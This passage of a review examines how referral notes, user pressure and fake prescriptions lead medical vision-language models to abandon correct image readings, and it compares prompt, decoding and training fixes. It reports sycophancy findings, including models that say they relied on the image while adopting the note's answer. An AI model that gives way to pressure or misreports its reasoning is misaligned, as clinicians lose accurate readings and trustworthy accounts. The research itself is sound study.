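These results come from models that could barely do the task, with the best identifying the finding on 36% of images. This is partly because the answer options overlapped. A model had to pick one of 12 findings, and pneumonia, consolidation and opacity were separate choices, even though pneumonia often appears as a consolidation and a consolidation is an opacity. A model that moved from "consolidation" to "pneumonia" after reading the note counted as having switched to a wrong answer, although many radiologists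 would accept both. The commercial models also ran at minimal reasoning effort and returned a single letter, which is not how anyone would use them to draft a report. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to prefer the image in a conflict, it switched less often in response to misleading reports and preliminary notes, so the switching rates depend partly on the prompt.

A single radiologist, one of the paper's three authors, confirmed the finding on each image, chose the wrong finding to suggest, and wrote the misleading texts. In an audit, the second radiologist judged the suggested finding plausible for the patient in only 31 of 51 cases, with 16 uncertain and four of concern. Implausible suggestions should be easier to resist, so the test may be easier than one based on referrers' honest mistakes. The images come from the public MIMIC-CXR collection, and Lee and colleagues could not check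 which models had trained on it.

### Swapped text that may have contained the answer

Restrepo and colleagues (2026) reported the largest drop in accuracy in a chest X-ray test. They showed eight models 1,000 X-rays, half of them normal and half showing exactly one of five abnormalities, and asked whether each X-ray was abnormal. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time when the accompanying text matched the X-ray, but 18% of the time when the text came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 83% to 17%.

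The paper describes the swapped text in two incompatible ways. Its formal definition calls the text the "clinical indication/history text", but the preceding paragraph calls it a report "describing radiological findings and clinical interpretation", and the discussion treats it as an interpretation made after looking at the image. Restrepo and colleagues also used the word "reports" in the title of their 2025 paper on the same method. The difference matters because a swapped indication is a misleading referral note, while a swapped report is a radiologist's reading of somebody else's X-ray.

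The scores don't show how much of the report GPT-5 was given. It was right 83% of the time from the text alone. The correct answers came from software that reads the reports, so a model given the full report should have done better. In Shahid and Iqbal's experiment, a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.979 from the findings and impression and 0.749 from the indication. On a balanced set, under the equal-variance model, those correspond to accuracies of about 92% and 68%, and GPT-5's 83% is between them. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different findings and patients. Anyone citing the 18% as evidence about referral notes should first check the prompts in the paper's supplement or public code.

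The models seem to have relied almost entirely on the text, whatever it was. The two strongest models scored 83% with matching text and 17% with the opposite patient's text, the same scores a reader would get by ignoring the image and always following the text. When the researchers kept the text and swapped the image instead, GPT-5's accuracy against the original diagnosis went from 83% to 82%.

Following the text over the image need not be irrational. GPT-5 was right 67% of the time from the image alone and 83% of the time from the text, which are likelihood ratios of about 2 and 5. A reader applying Bayes' rule to those averages should follow the text when the two disagree, if nothing in the prompt warns of a mix-up and the only permitted answers are yes and no. The case for calling it deference rests on the clear images. Some of the 1,000 X-rays must have been obvious enough to outweigh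 a text that is wrong one time in six, and a model that could tell which ones would have scored above 17% with swapped text and above 83% with matching text. For two of the open models, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA 1.5, the text had no useful image reading to override, since their image-only accuracy was exactly 50%.

Exam results show the same dependence on text. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* tested eight models on 233 questions from Japan's radiology board examination. The best, OpenAI's o3, scored 72% with the images and 67% without them, and adding the images significantly improved the scores of only two models. A model's high score on questions that come with a case history is therefore weak evidence that it can read an image.

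Restrepo and colleagues ran a second experiment with longer notes. Before the current text, they placed up to five invented old reports, such as a knee X-ray or a brain MRI, and made each one normal if the current X-ray was abnormal, and vice versa. With five reports, LLaVA 1.5's accuracy fell from 79% to 66%, while GPT-5's fell only from 86% to 84%. GPT-5's small drop is reassuring about how it handles clutter, but not about how it reads images, because the text matching the current X-ray was still in the prompt. GPT-5 could ignore the old reports and keep following that text. One of the five reports also described an earlier chest X-ray that contradicted the current one, which a radiologist would consider relevant.

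### Users who push a wrong answer

Several tests measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Sycophancy rates often appear alongside results on clinical context, but the texts used in sycophancy tests read more like arguments than referral notes.

EchoBench, by Yuan and colleagues, is the broadest of these tests. It has 2,122 medical images from 18 clinical departments and 90 prompts in which a patient, medical student or physician favors a wrong diagnosis. The researchers tested 24 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the user's wrong answer 46% of the time, the lowest rate among the commercial models, and GPT-4.1 did so 59% of the time. These rates include errors that the models would have made anyway. Without any suggestion, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 34% of the questions and Claude on 43%. Even if all of those errors had matched the user's suggestion, GPT-4.1 would still have changed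 its answer to match the user's on at least 25% of questions, and Claude on at least 3%. The true figures must be higher, but they can't be calculated from the published ones.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models are especially susceptible to authority. Their results don't show this clearly for physicians, whose prompts most resemble a referrer's note. On average across the three kinds of prompt for each speaker, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians 55% of the time, patients 59% and medical students 63%. Claude agreed with physicians 47% of the time, patients 44% and medical students 46%.

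A model that readily accepts wrong suggestions does not necessarily make good use of right ones, so wrong and right notes need separate tests. When told that an answer was wrong and given the correct one as a hint, GPT-4.1 corrected only 17% of its errors. It corrected 40% when the hint left out the correct answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which agreed with wrong suggestions about as often, corrected 96% with the correct answer and 51% without it. GPT-4.1's lower rate with the correct answer is odd enough to suggest that something in the wording of the hint interfered.

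Models with medical training did worst in EchoBench. Three of the four agreed with the wrong suggestion at least 77% of the time, and LLaVA-Med did so 99% of the time, compared with 55% for the general model LLaVA. The researchers attribute this mainly to models failing to follow the instructions, which is a different fault from deference. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* also reports a "specialization paradox", with switch rates of 70.5% for medical models, 53.3% for general open ones and 43.6% for commercial ones. These rates don't apply to ordinary cases, because the test kept only questions on which social pressure had already changed a model's answer. Results for individual models also differ between the two tests. MedDr averaged 75% in the second test, but its 58% in EchoBench was the lowest of the medical models. In Lee and colleagues' test,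 NV-Reason, a specialist chest X-ray model, was among the steadiest models, while MedGemma, another medical model, was among the least steady. Medical training doesn't predict the results well enough to be a criterion for buying a model.

The newest of these experiments, by Ahmed and colleagues, is from October 2026. Four small open models answered yes/no questions about scans, and a simulated user then disputed each correct answer for up to ten turns. In half of the conversations, the user attached a fabricated prescription. Without being told that the documents were synthetic, the models abandoned 80% of 6,488 correct answers. That figure includes every answer a model abandoned at any point in the ten turns, and a referral note does not apply such repeated pressure.

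Two details are more useful than the total. Under one script, Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned 90% of its correct answers when shown the fake prescription, up from 46% without it. Under another, Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model from the same company, abandoned 51% with the prescription, down from 78% without it. The same text can evidently make one model more likely to abandon a correct answer and another less likely, so a hospital that changes models has to test again. In 915 conversations, a model dismissed the prescription while still holding the correct answer, but in 40% of them it later gave in. Some replies stated that the prescription did not override the scan and then adopted the prescription's answer. A statement in an AI report that the model considered the note and relied on the image is therefore not evidence that it did.

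### True facts and real indications

A note can mislead without containing a false statement or suggesting a diagnosis. Shi and Tong (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model*, gave the open model Qwen3-VL images from 42 patients with bone tumors or similar lesions, along with each patient's age, sex and a minimal history. Five patients had recently been injured. Shi and Tong discuss four of them and report that the model nearly always put a fracture or another injury first.

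One patient was a 15-year-old boy with a day-old thigh injury. The scan showed an osteosarcoma, a malignant bone tumor, with a soft-tissue mass about 13 cm long. The model diagnosed a fracture through the growth plate when prompted to act as a radiologist, and in one version it described the mass as swelling and bleeding in the bone marrow. When prompted instead to act as a bone-tumor surgeon, it kept a tumor with a fracture among its possible diagnoses.

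The case shows how a true detail in the history could lead a model to miss a cancer, but it does not show that mentioning the injury caused this error. Shi and Tong never ran the model without the history, so it might have missed the tumor anyway. Working from smartphone photographs of a computer screen, the model gave the right first diagnosis for only 29% of patients in the role of a radiologist and 19% in the role of a surgeon. The boy did have a fracture, because the tumor had weakened the bone, so the model's answer was more incomplete than invented. The experiment needs to be repeated with the injury removed from the text, which would take an afternoon.

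Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CCD*, did compare reports with and without the note. They had LLaVA-Med write chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR images, then added the patient's real indication to the prompt. They scored five findings by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed findings and false ones:

| Finding | No added text | With indication | With imaging technique only |
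|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 43.1 | 37.5 | 39.4 |
| Enlarged heart | 7.5 | 14.4 | 8.0 |
| Consolidation | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Edema | 11.6 | 15.1 | 0.9 |
| Pleural effusion | 54.2 | 48.4 | 53.2 |

The average of the five barely changed, falling from 23.8 to 23.6, much as in Kang and colleagues' experiment. But the enlarged heart gained seven points, while atelectasis and effusion each lost about six. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is often part of a patient's known history, so the indication helps the model mention it, while detecting effusion and atelectasis requires a close look at the image, which the text may discourage.

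That explanation is plausible, but the last column of the table is a reason for caution. The technique section describes how the X-ray was taken and contains nothing about the patient's illness. Adding it still cut the edema score from 11.6 to 0.9, a larger change than the indication caused for any finding. This model's reports shift when almost any text is added, so the researchers can't attribute the indication's gains and losses to its clinical content. They also scored the model against reports by radiologists who had usually seen the indication, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model read the images better.

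### What carries over to a referral note

Three of these experiments used text that a referrer could have sent. Lee and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used the patients' own indications, and Huppertz and colleagues supplied complaints. In the two experiments that scored diagnoses, adding accurate clinical text raised overall accuracy, and about three in ten of the answers that the models had got right from the image became wrong (31% and 29%). Some of these changes are due to instability in the models' answers. But a hospital should expect both effects even when referral notes are accurate.

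The best available estimate for mistaken notes comes from Lee and colleagues' test, where misleading indications steered models away from 14% to 26% of their correct answers. This is far below the 73% that Buckley and colleagues found with the colleague's sentence or the 78% for preliminary notes. The same ten models followed preliminary notes much more than indications. Any reader should do the same, since a colleague who has looked at the image knows more about it than one who has not. But it is unclear whether the models were responding to that difference. They may have followed the preliminary notes because those were more assertive, and Lee and colleagues did not vary tone and source separately.

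None of the experiments isolates the effect of a suggested diagnosis by adding it to unchanged facts. Lee and colleagues altered indications that mixed facts with suspicions. In Buckley and colleagues' experiment, a colleague cited a history, and in Yuan and colleagues', users gave opinions in prompts that had already proved persuasive. So we don't yet know whether removing the suspicion and keeping the facts would prevent most of the harm for models, which is what a developer most needs to know. For now, the evidence from humans is a better guide, and it favors including the site of a patient's pain over a suspected diagnosis.

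The main limitation of these results is that the models read images poorly. For GPT-5.5, the patient's own indication added 16 correct answers in 240 and the misleading one removed six, so notes would help on balance if more than about 27% of them were as good as the patients' own. That threshold is low mostly because GPT-5.5 had few correct answers for a misleading note to overturn, so it is weak support for supplying notes. If a model read 90% of images correctly and misleading notes overturned 14% of its correct answers, it would lose 12.6 percentage points, while perfect notes could add at most 10. About 56% of its notes would have to be right for it to break even, or 70% if misleading notes overturned 26% of its correct answers. A model that reads images better might also be harder to mislead, which would lower those thresholds.

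The most recent commercial models in these experiments are the three that Lee and colleagues queried in May 2026, which their developers have since replaced. None of the experiments tested a product that regulators have cleared for reading medical images. Neither vendors nor critics can therefore assume that the switch rates in these papers apply to a vendor's system, even if it reads X-rays well.

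## Finding the causes and changing the model or prompt

A vision-language model could defer to a referral note for at least three reasons. Notes may have predicted the right answers well in its training data, so it learned to rely on them. It may read images so poorly that it falls back on the text. Or its developers may have trained it on people's ratings of its answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them.

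A developer who knew the cause could choose a matching fix, such as training on less reliable notes, using a better image network or changing the feedback. Most published fixes change the prompt without first finding the cause. Several make models accept fewer wrong suggestions. But the tests rarely include correct suggestions, so they can't distinguish a model that now weighs notes better from one that ignores them.

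### Observations that would separate the causes

| Possible cause | Change that should reduce deference |
|---|---|
| Notes were reliable in training | Retrain on the same images with notes that are wrong more often |
| Weak image reading | Use clearer images or a better image network |
| Training on human approval | Present the same text without a speaker, or test the model as it was before that training |

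Shahid and Iqbal's classifiers show how the first cause could arise even without a user to agree with. In their data, the indication alone predicted the reported findings better than two X-rays did, so a network trained to minimize errors on such data will rely on the note. Deleting the names of the five findings and their synonyms from the indications left the AUROC at about 0.75, so the network must be using indirect clues. For example, a history of heart failure makes fluid in the lungs more likely.

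However, this result can't separate the first cause from the second, because the network that read the images was trained on everyday photographs and read them poorly. Someone could repeat the experiment with a network trained on X-rays, then add misleading notes. If the new classifier wasn't misled by the notes, weak image reading was probably the main problem. If it still followed them on clear images, the reliability of its training notes would be the better explanation.

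### Whether better image readers resist more

Yuan and colleagues found that models accepted wrong suggestions less often in the clinical departments where they were more accurate without suggestions. This fits the second cause, but part of the pattern comes from how the study calculates its sycophancy rate, which low accuracy raises even for a model that ignores the user.

In Lee and colleagues' chest X-ray test, MedGemma and GPT-5.5 did about equally well without a note, but misleading indications reduced MedGemma's correct answers by a net 33 and GPT-5.5's by only six. This difference is harder to explain by weak image reading.

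In *To Agree or To Be Right?*, Aranya and Desai (2026) tested six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,151 medical image questions. After each correct answer, they told the model that a senior radiologist or a panel of five radiologists disagreed, or that professional guidelines favored a different answer. The models that seemed best grounded in the image changed their answers most often. Qwen3-VL had the best grounding score and never kept its answer. One would expect the opposite if weak image reading were the main cause of deference.

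This result is weaker than it looks because both of the paper's scores depend on confidence. The grounding score measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, so a confident model tends to look well grounded. The sycophancy score weights each abandoned answer by the model's confidence in it, so a confident model that changes its answer also looks more sycophantic. On VQA-RAD, one of the three question sets, replacing the sycophancy score with the share of answers each model kept weakens the rank correlation from 0.60 to 0.37 in absolute value. With only six models, a correlation of 0.37 is almost no evidence of a link. LLaVA-1.5 also breaks the pattern, since it had the worst grounding score and kept fewer than 1% of its answers.

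Aranya and Desai suggest, as a possible explanation, that training on human feedback could make a model both more accurate and more obedient. They did not compare any model before and after such training.

### Removing the speaker and moving the text

Bhowal and colleagues came closer to testing the third cause by presenting the same text to a model in different ways. The text was the model's own reasoning, with one clinical detail changed so that it implied a different answer, which they gave back to the model as evidence. They tested two fairly small medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma.

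The original prompt told the models to trust the evidence. When the researchers removed that instruction, the share of answers MedGemma changed fell from 55.9% to 46.9%. LLaVA-Med's share rose from 36.3% to 38.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. The instruction therefore explains about a sixth of MedGemma's switches and apparently none of LLaVA-Med's.

With the trust line gone, they varied the label on the text:

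| Label on the same text | LLaVA-Med answers changed | MedGemma answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence" | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| "A senior radiologist's note" | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| "A medical student's note" | 25.3% | 42.5% |
| "Your own earlier finding" | 18.4% | 45.9% |

Naming a senior radiologist produced fewer switches in LLaVA-Med than naming nobody, whereas deference to people should have produced more. (The paper attributes LLaVA-Med's whole spread to the "own earlier finding" label, but the senior radiologist's label alone accounts for a drop of 11 points.) MedGemma switched slightly more often for the senior radiologist than for the student. This could come from approval training, or MedGemma may have learned that senior doctors are more often right.

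The researchers also inserted the text where the model's own reasoning would normally go and let the model continue from there. Both models followed the text more often in this position, where it had no outside speaker. LLaVA-Med gave the answer that the edited text implied 73.5% of the time, up from 33.3% when the text was presented as evidence. MedGemma's rate rose from 55.9% to 61.6%.

Finally, they put the text back as evidence, restored the trust line and replaced the image with a gray rectangle. LLaVA-Med's switch rate rose from 36.3% to 38.7%, and MedGemma's from 55.9% to 68.3%. The real image had evidently prevented few switches, which is consistent with either of the first two causes.

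This is fairly good evidence that text can outweigh an image even when there is no speaker to agree with, so developers shouldn't expect much from removing the referrer's name and title from notes. It doesn't rule out approval training as a cause, since that training may teach a model to accept whatever the user supplies, however it is labelled. A model's answer should also follow from its own reasoning anyway, and the edited texts described the image, which a referrer usually hasn't seen. A better test would give the same misleading notes to one model before and after its approval training.

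### Instructions, warnings and worked examples

The cheapest fix is to tell the model to trust the image. Restrepo and colleagues tried this and saw no meaningful change. Lee and colleagues had more success with GPT-5.5, in a small trial on the 73 X-rays that it had originally read correctly. The table shows how many of those answers became wrong under each instruction:

| Instruction | Misleading earlier report | Misleading preliminary note |
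|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 54.8% | 76.7% |
| Treat the current image as the primary evidence | 57.5% | 75.3% |
| Prefer the image when the text disagrees with it | 37.0% | 41.1% |

The last instruction may have worked better because it specifies what the model should do in a conflict. Lee and colleagues list the misleading indication as a condition they tried but give no result for it, so the trial doesn't show how much the instruction helps with referral notes. They also didn't rerun any of the supporting texts.

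Those missing runs matter because a model that followed the successful instruction perfectly would keep its image reading whenever the note disagreed. The note could then never correct an error, and the model would give the same answers as an image-only reader. GPT-5.5 would lose all 16 of the correct answers that the patients' own indications added in the main test. A better instruction might tell the model to prefer the image when the finding is clear and to report the disagreement when the finding is faint, but that would need testing too.

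Yuan and colleagues tested a warning and worked examples on all 24 of their models. The warning told the model never to accept a user's claim without checking it against the image and medical knowledge, and it reduced GPT-4.1's rate of agreement with wrong suggestions from 59.2% to 35.4%. Showing the model an example of blind agreement to avoid brought the rate to 36.0%, and adding an example of independent reasoning brought it to 33.7%. With both examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate fell from 46.0% to 28.5%. LLaVA-Med's rate fell only from 98.8% to 96.1%.

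Even without a suggestion, the models would have made some of the errors counted as remaining agreement, so the raw figures may understate how much these prompts reduced deference in the stronger models.

Yuan and colleagues also report that the fixes did not reduce accuracy on questions without a suggestion. That is reassuring about side effects, but it doesn't show whether a warned model also ignores correct suggestions. They tested correct suggestions, but report no results for that test with the warning or the worked examples. They also tested the fixes on the same kinds of persuasive prompt that the worked examples taught the model to resist, so a hospital can't assume the fixes will work as well on a terse "?PNA".

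### Filtering the note before answering

*Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* proposes a more elaborate prompt, called VIPER, that makes the model filter the text before answering. Within a single response, the model first summarizes the case, keeping image features, measurements and objective medical facts, and leaving out criticism, emotional appeals and claims about what other people think. It then cites the visual evidence and answers.

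The researchers tried VIPER on cases in which social pressure had already made a model abandon a correct answer. Averaged over 16 models, VIPER recovered the correct answer in 40.6% of these cases. Asking the model to reason step by step recovered 24.5%, and telling it to act as a confident expert recovered about 36%. VIPER's lead of about five points over the expert instruction shrinks to three and a half without Qwen2.5-VL-32B, on which VIPER recovered 94.7%. Because the researchers selected cases that had failed, almost any change of wording might have corrected some of them, so a neutral rewording would have been a useful control.

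The paper argues that pressure draws the model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of its input) toward the social text, and that VIPER reverses this. Average attention to that text was 0.076 under pressure and 0.052 with VIPER. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it almost as far, to 0.054, but recovered many fewer answers. Attention may be part of the mechanism, but it doesn't explain why VIPER did better.

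VIPER also did badly against expert corrections, the pressure that most resembles a referrer's opinion. It recovered only 20.3% of the answers that models had abandoned after these corrections, compared with 55.0% of those abandoned after appeals to ethics or cost. The original text stays in the prompt while the model writes its summary, so it can influence the summary too. The researchers suggest that a model may leave out image features that contradict the expert.

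In principle, a filter preserves more useful history than an instruction to trust the image does. It would presumably keep a fever, which is an objective fact, but might remove "concern for pneumonia". The experiment can't confirm this, because it measured only recovery from pressure toward wrong answers. Its seven fixed templates also included emotional appeals and claims of consensus, which the filter's instructions specifically tell the model to omit. The filter could be less effective against forms of pressure that its instructions don't cover.

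### Contrastive decoding

Developers can also change how a model chooses its words. A model writes a report by giving every possible next word a probability. Contrastive decoding runs the model twice with different inputs and combines the two sets of probabilities before choosing. In visual contrastive decoding, one run uses the real image and the other a distorted copy. If a word is just as likely with the distorted copy, it probably came from the text, so the method favors words that the real image made more likely. For one word against another:

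> adjusted odds = (odds with real image)^(1 + α) ÷ (odds with distorted image)^α

The developer sets α, which controls the strength of the adjustment. Suppose α is 1, the odds of pneumonia based on the note alone are 4, and the image has a likelihood ratio of 0.05. The correct odds are then 0.2, a probability of 17%. A model that uses only part of the image's evidence might reach odds of 0.9 (47%). If the distorted copy contains no useful evidence, the second run gives odds of 4, and the adjusted odds are 0.9² ÷ 4, or about 0.2, which is correct.

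For a model that had already weighed the image properly, the same adjustment gives 0.2² ÷ 4 = 0.01, or about 1%, which is far too confident. The note keeps its full weight in both cases, so visual contrastive decoding amplifies the image's evidence without discarding the history. This helps a model that was using too little of that evidence, but it won't correct one that counts the referrer's opinion twice.

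Zhang and colleagues compared this method with their own, which adds an image-only classifier. Their method runs the report generator twice, once with its usual prompt and once with a list of the classifier's detected findings added to that prompt. It blends the two runs, then raises or lowers the odds of each finding's name according to the classifier's confidence, by a factor of up to about three at the default settings.

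Zhang and colleagues tested their method on MAIRA-2, a chest X-ray report generator. On MIMIC-CXR images, the method raised MAIRA-2's score for five common findings from 16.1 to 27.1 out of 100, compared with 19.2 for visual contrastive decoding. The gains on two other collections were 16 points and one point.

The classifier never receives the note, so the referrer can't have influenced the evidence it adds, and the generator can still use the history. In principle, that makes this design the most promising of these fixes. But the scores measure agreement with radiologists' reports, and a generator could score better without becoming harder to mislead.

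The method may also suppress rare findings, because it uses the classifier's odds directly and those odds reflect how common each finding was in training. Suppose 2% of patients have a finding and the image multiplies its odds by ten. An accurate classifier would give the finding a probability of about 17%. Because that is below 50%, the method would make the generator less likely to mention the finding, even though the image supports it.

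### Training on mismatched notes

A developer could instead address the first cause by pairing some training images with other patients' notes and keeping the correct reading of the image as the target. The model would then learn that notes can be wrong. How much it relies on them would depend on how many notes the developer swaps and how.

The doctor in the earlier example writes "pneumonia?" for 60% of the patients who have it and 20% of those who don't, so her suspicion has a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose 10% of the training patients have pneumonia, so 24% of all the notes mention it. If the developer replaces half of the notes with random ones, the suspicion appears for 42% of the patients with pneumonia and 22% of those without. The ratio falls to about 1.9, and a model that learns this ratio perfectly will give her real notes too little weight.

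Deliberately misleading notes have an even larger effect. If the developer rewrites half of the notes to always point the wrong way, the notes mention suspected pneumonia for 30% of patients with pneumonia and 60% of those without it. The ratio is now 0.5, so the model learns that a doctor's suspicion of pneumonia is evidence against it. This model would score very well on a test that uses misleading notes. To avoid this problem, the share of wrong notes in training should be close to the share in the hospital, unless the developer adjusts for the difference afterwards.

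The swapped notes also have to be plausible. If a chest X-ray comes with a note about a sore knee, the model can learn to detect the mismatch and still follow every wrong note that is plausible. The target readings should come from people who did not see the notes, for the same reason as in a test.

Shahid and Iqbal tried a milder form of training that hid inputs instead of falsifying them. For part of the training, they withheld the note 30% of the time and the second image 30% of the time. They also added a penalty that pushed the classifier's predictions from partial inputs toward its predictions from complete ones. Compared with ordinary training, the classifier's AUROC barely changed (0.783 against 0.780), and its probabilities became somewhat less accurate.

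This approach prepares a classifier for missing notes, but every note used in training still belongs to the right patient, so the classifier doesn't learn to discount a note when one is present. The penalty may even make the image reading less independent, because it trains the classifier to predict from the image what its output would be with the note.

Aranya and Desai cite work by Wei and colleagues in which training text-only models on synthetic examples partly reduced sycophancy. It is not yet known whether this would carry over to notes and images.

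### Why ignoring every note can be worse

A model that ignores all notes has a switch-to-wrong rate of zero, so it gets a perfect score on any misleading-note test. But it also misses every correction that a good note would have led it to make.

Here is what three fixes would do to the invented model from the section on test design, in correct readings gained or lost per 1,000 images:

| Fix | Supporting notes | Misleading notes | Share of notes that must be right to break even | Net change if 90% are right |
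|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +70 | −305 | 81% | +32.5 |
| Halves the effect of every note | +35 | −152.5 | 81% | +16 |
| Halves the effect of misleading notes only | +70 | −152.5 | 69% | +48 |
| Ignores every note | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The two halving fixes score the same on a misleading-note test. But halving the effect of every note leaves the break-even point unchanged and halves the hospital's gain from the notes, while the selective fix increases that gain. The model that ignores every note scores best on the test but performs worst at this hospital among the models in the table.

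At a hospital where only 60% of the notes were right, the ranking would change, and ignoring the notes would be the best of the four options. The unfixed model would lose 80 correct readings per 1,000 images, and the selective fix would still lose 19. A hospital may also accept a lower average to protect the patients whose referrers are wrong, but it needs both sets of results to see how much lower the average would be.

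A developer should write the fix using one set of notes and test it on another, preferably from different referrers. Otherwise, a prompt that only works on wording like "concern for pneumonia" could pass the test and then fail on the shorthand "?PNA".

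## Choosing when the note is disclosed

A hospital usually can't retrain the model it buys, but it may be able to control when the model receives the referral note. In 2002, the pediatric radiologist N. Thorne Griscom suggested that radiologists look at the images first and read the history afterwards. They would form a first impression without the referrer's influence, and would still have the history before finishing the report. Staged disclosure builds on this idea by having the reader write down an interpretation before seeing some or all of the note.

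Radiologists still advise each other to review the images before reading the referrer's diagnosis. In *Let us talk about mistakes*, Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues (2024) recommend this as a protection against framing, followed by checking the findings against that diagnosis. But in the same table they recommend gathering all the available findings before making a diagnosis, to avoid anchoring. To follow both recommendations, a radiologist has to treat the first look as provisional, which is not easy.

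### What happens when people read the history late

Joann Elmore and colleagues had made a similar recommendation in the 1990s, after an experiment in which ten radiologists read mammograms from the same 100 women twice, five months apart (University of Washington, 1996). The radiologists had the full history on one occasion and only the woman's age on the other. An "alerting" history, such as a lump or a family history of breast cancer, led them to recommend more tests for women who did not have cancer. A history with nothing alarming falsely reassured them about some women who had cancer. Elmore and colleagues concluded that radiologists should form a preliminary opinion before reading the history, but should always have it available, partly because a lump affects which extra views they need.

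The experiment doesn't show that this order works, because nobody in it read the history late. Some of the extra tests were also reasonable, since a lump makes cancer more likely. *The impact of clinical history on mammographic interpretations* reports that only 18 of the women had cancer, so the evidence on false reassurance is thin. The ten radiologists read five of the cases a third time with a false history, and on average four of them changed their diagnosis. Some of those changes could be ordinary inconsistency, since there was no plain repeat reading for comparison.

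Berbaum's group tested the effect of when readers receive the history in 1994. Nine readers interpreted 64 children's chest and abdominal X-rays three times, at four-month intervals. Castillo and colleagues give the accuracy, measured from ROC curves, as 0.745 when readers had the history before viewing the image, 0.693 when they got it after viewing, and 0.675 when they never got it. Compared with no history, accuracy was 0.070 higher with the history first and 0.018 higher with it late, about a quarter of the gain. Castillo and colleagues conclude that late information was of no benefit. The difference between late history and no history was not significant, but that doesn't rule out a benefit.

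If a history were useful only for showing how likely each disease was, a radiologist could use it just as well after reading the image. The 1994 result therefore suggests that the history changed how the readers looked at the image. Perhaps they used it to decide where to search, and those who had already finished searching did not go back. They may also have anchored on their first answer. In either case, a person who followed Griscom's order would lose most of the benefit of a true history unless she looked at the image again as carefully as before.

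The experiment provides much less evidence about whether late disclosure protects against a false history, because the histories it used were appropriate to the images. It measured only what readers lost by waiting for the history.

Unlike a human reader, a model can read an image without the note and then read it again with the note in a new session, where the first reading cannot influence the second. The hospital then has an image-only reading as well as the full-note reading it would have got anyway.

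The sessions have to be separate because, if the note arrives in the same conversation, the model also reads its own first answer and could stick to it, as a person might. Even in a separate session, the note may not help the model search the image. In many vision-language models, a separate network converts the image into numbers before the text is used, so a note about a sore rib can't recover a detail that this network has already lost. A developer could get around this by having the software enlarge the painful area and read it again.

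### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic scientists have developed staged disclosure further than radiologists have. An examiner who compares a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's clean print may start to see the suspect's features in the smudge. *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter, proposed controlling the order in which examiners receive information when interpreting DNA. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) extended the idea into linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner analyzes the crime-scene evidence before seeing the suspect's sample. The paper also calls for examiners to state their confidence and for limits on the changes they can make after seeing the sample.

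The FBI adopted a more linear approach after it wrongly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the change was partly a response to official findings that circular reasoning had contributed to the mistake.

A later version of the method covers information that is relevant but could still bias the examiner, and a suggested diagnosis fits that description. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) explains its three criteria, which put the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. For a medical image, this suggests showing the reader the image first, then the facts in the note, and finally the suggested diagnosis. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet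 for applying the method to real cases, which a hospital could adapt.

The criteria can conflict. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement in an invented abuse case. Nineteen would first read the transcript of the police interview, then watch the recording and finish with the suspect's statement, while 16 would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Some considered the recording the most accurate evidence, but others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them. The criteria also conflict for an earlier radiology report, which is highly relevant but exposes the reader to someone else's conclusion.

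There is much more evidence that context biases forensic examiners than that sequencing reduces that bias. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review by Cooper and Meterko, in which 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines showed confirmation bias.

Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, tested delayed disclosure with 308 people, nearly all of whom had no professional experience of the task. Participants scored a fictional sex offender on a standard scale, which put his risk of reoffending below average, and then said whether their own assessment would differ from the scale's. Some read details that the scale doesn't use, such as his lack of empathy for the victim. Of those who never saw these details, 48% said their assessment would differ, compared with 76% of those who saw them before scoring and 72% of those who saw them afterwards.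 Nearly all who differed from the scale rated the risk higher.

Delaying the details therefore made little or no difference, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. With about 100 people in each group, the 95% interval for the four-point gap between 76% and 72% runs from roughly eight points worse with the delay to 16 points better.

Defenders of sequential unmasking objected that the method would exclude irrelevant details altogether rather than present them later. They also pointed out that participants were told the correct score before giving their own assessment, which doesn't happen in practice. They added that the design could not show how anyone's judgement changed. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) reply that forensic psychologists get little guidance on which information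 to consider, so they often use irrelevant details. They accept that future tests should use experts and the complete method.

The objection about exclusion is a good one, and the results from the group that never saw the details support it. The objection is less helpful for referral notes, because the suggested diagnosis may be real evidence and somebody has to consider it eventually.

Taken with Berbaum's result, this experiment suggests that late information might help a person little but do nearly as much harm as it would have done early. A late history can't easily make a radiologist see a shadow she has already passed over, but it can still change her conclusion. This is only a guess, because the tasks were so different. Still, it suggests that a hospital should keep the first reading where other people can see it, because making one doesn't necessarily protect the final judgement.

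### Four workflows for the same patient

Suppose a 67-year-old woman comes to an emergency department, and the referrer writes: "Cough and fever 5 days, pain low on right side of chest. Left upper lobe removed 2 years ago. ?pneumonia." Her X-ray shows no pneumonia. Her left lung is small because of the operation, and she has a faint right rib fracture from coughing.

The table compares four ways of giving an AI system this note. The comparison is inferred from the human experiments, not from trials of AI systems, and the model's answers below are invented to show how each workflow can fail.

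| Workflow | What the hospital records | What the radiologist sees | How she settles a disagreement | Cost in time |
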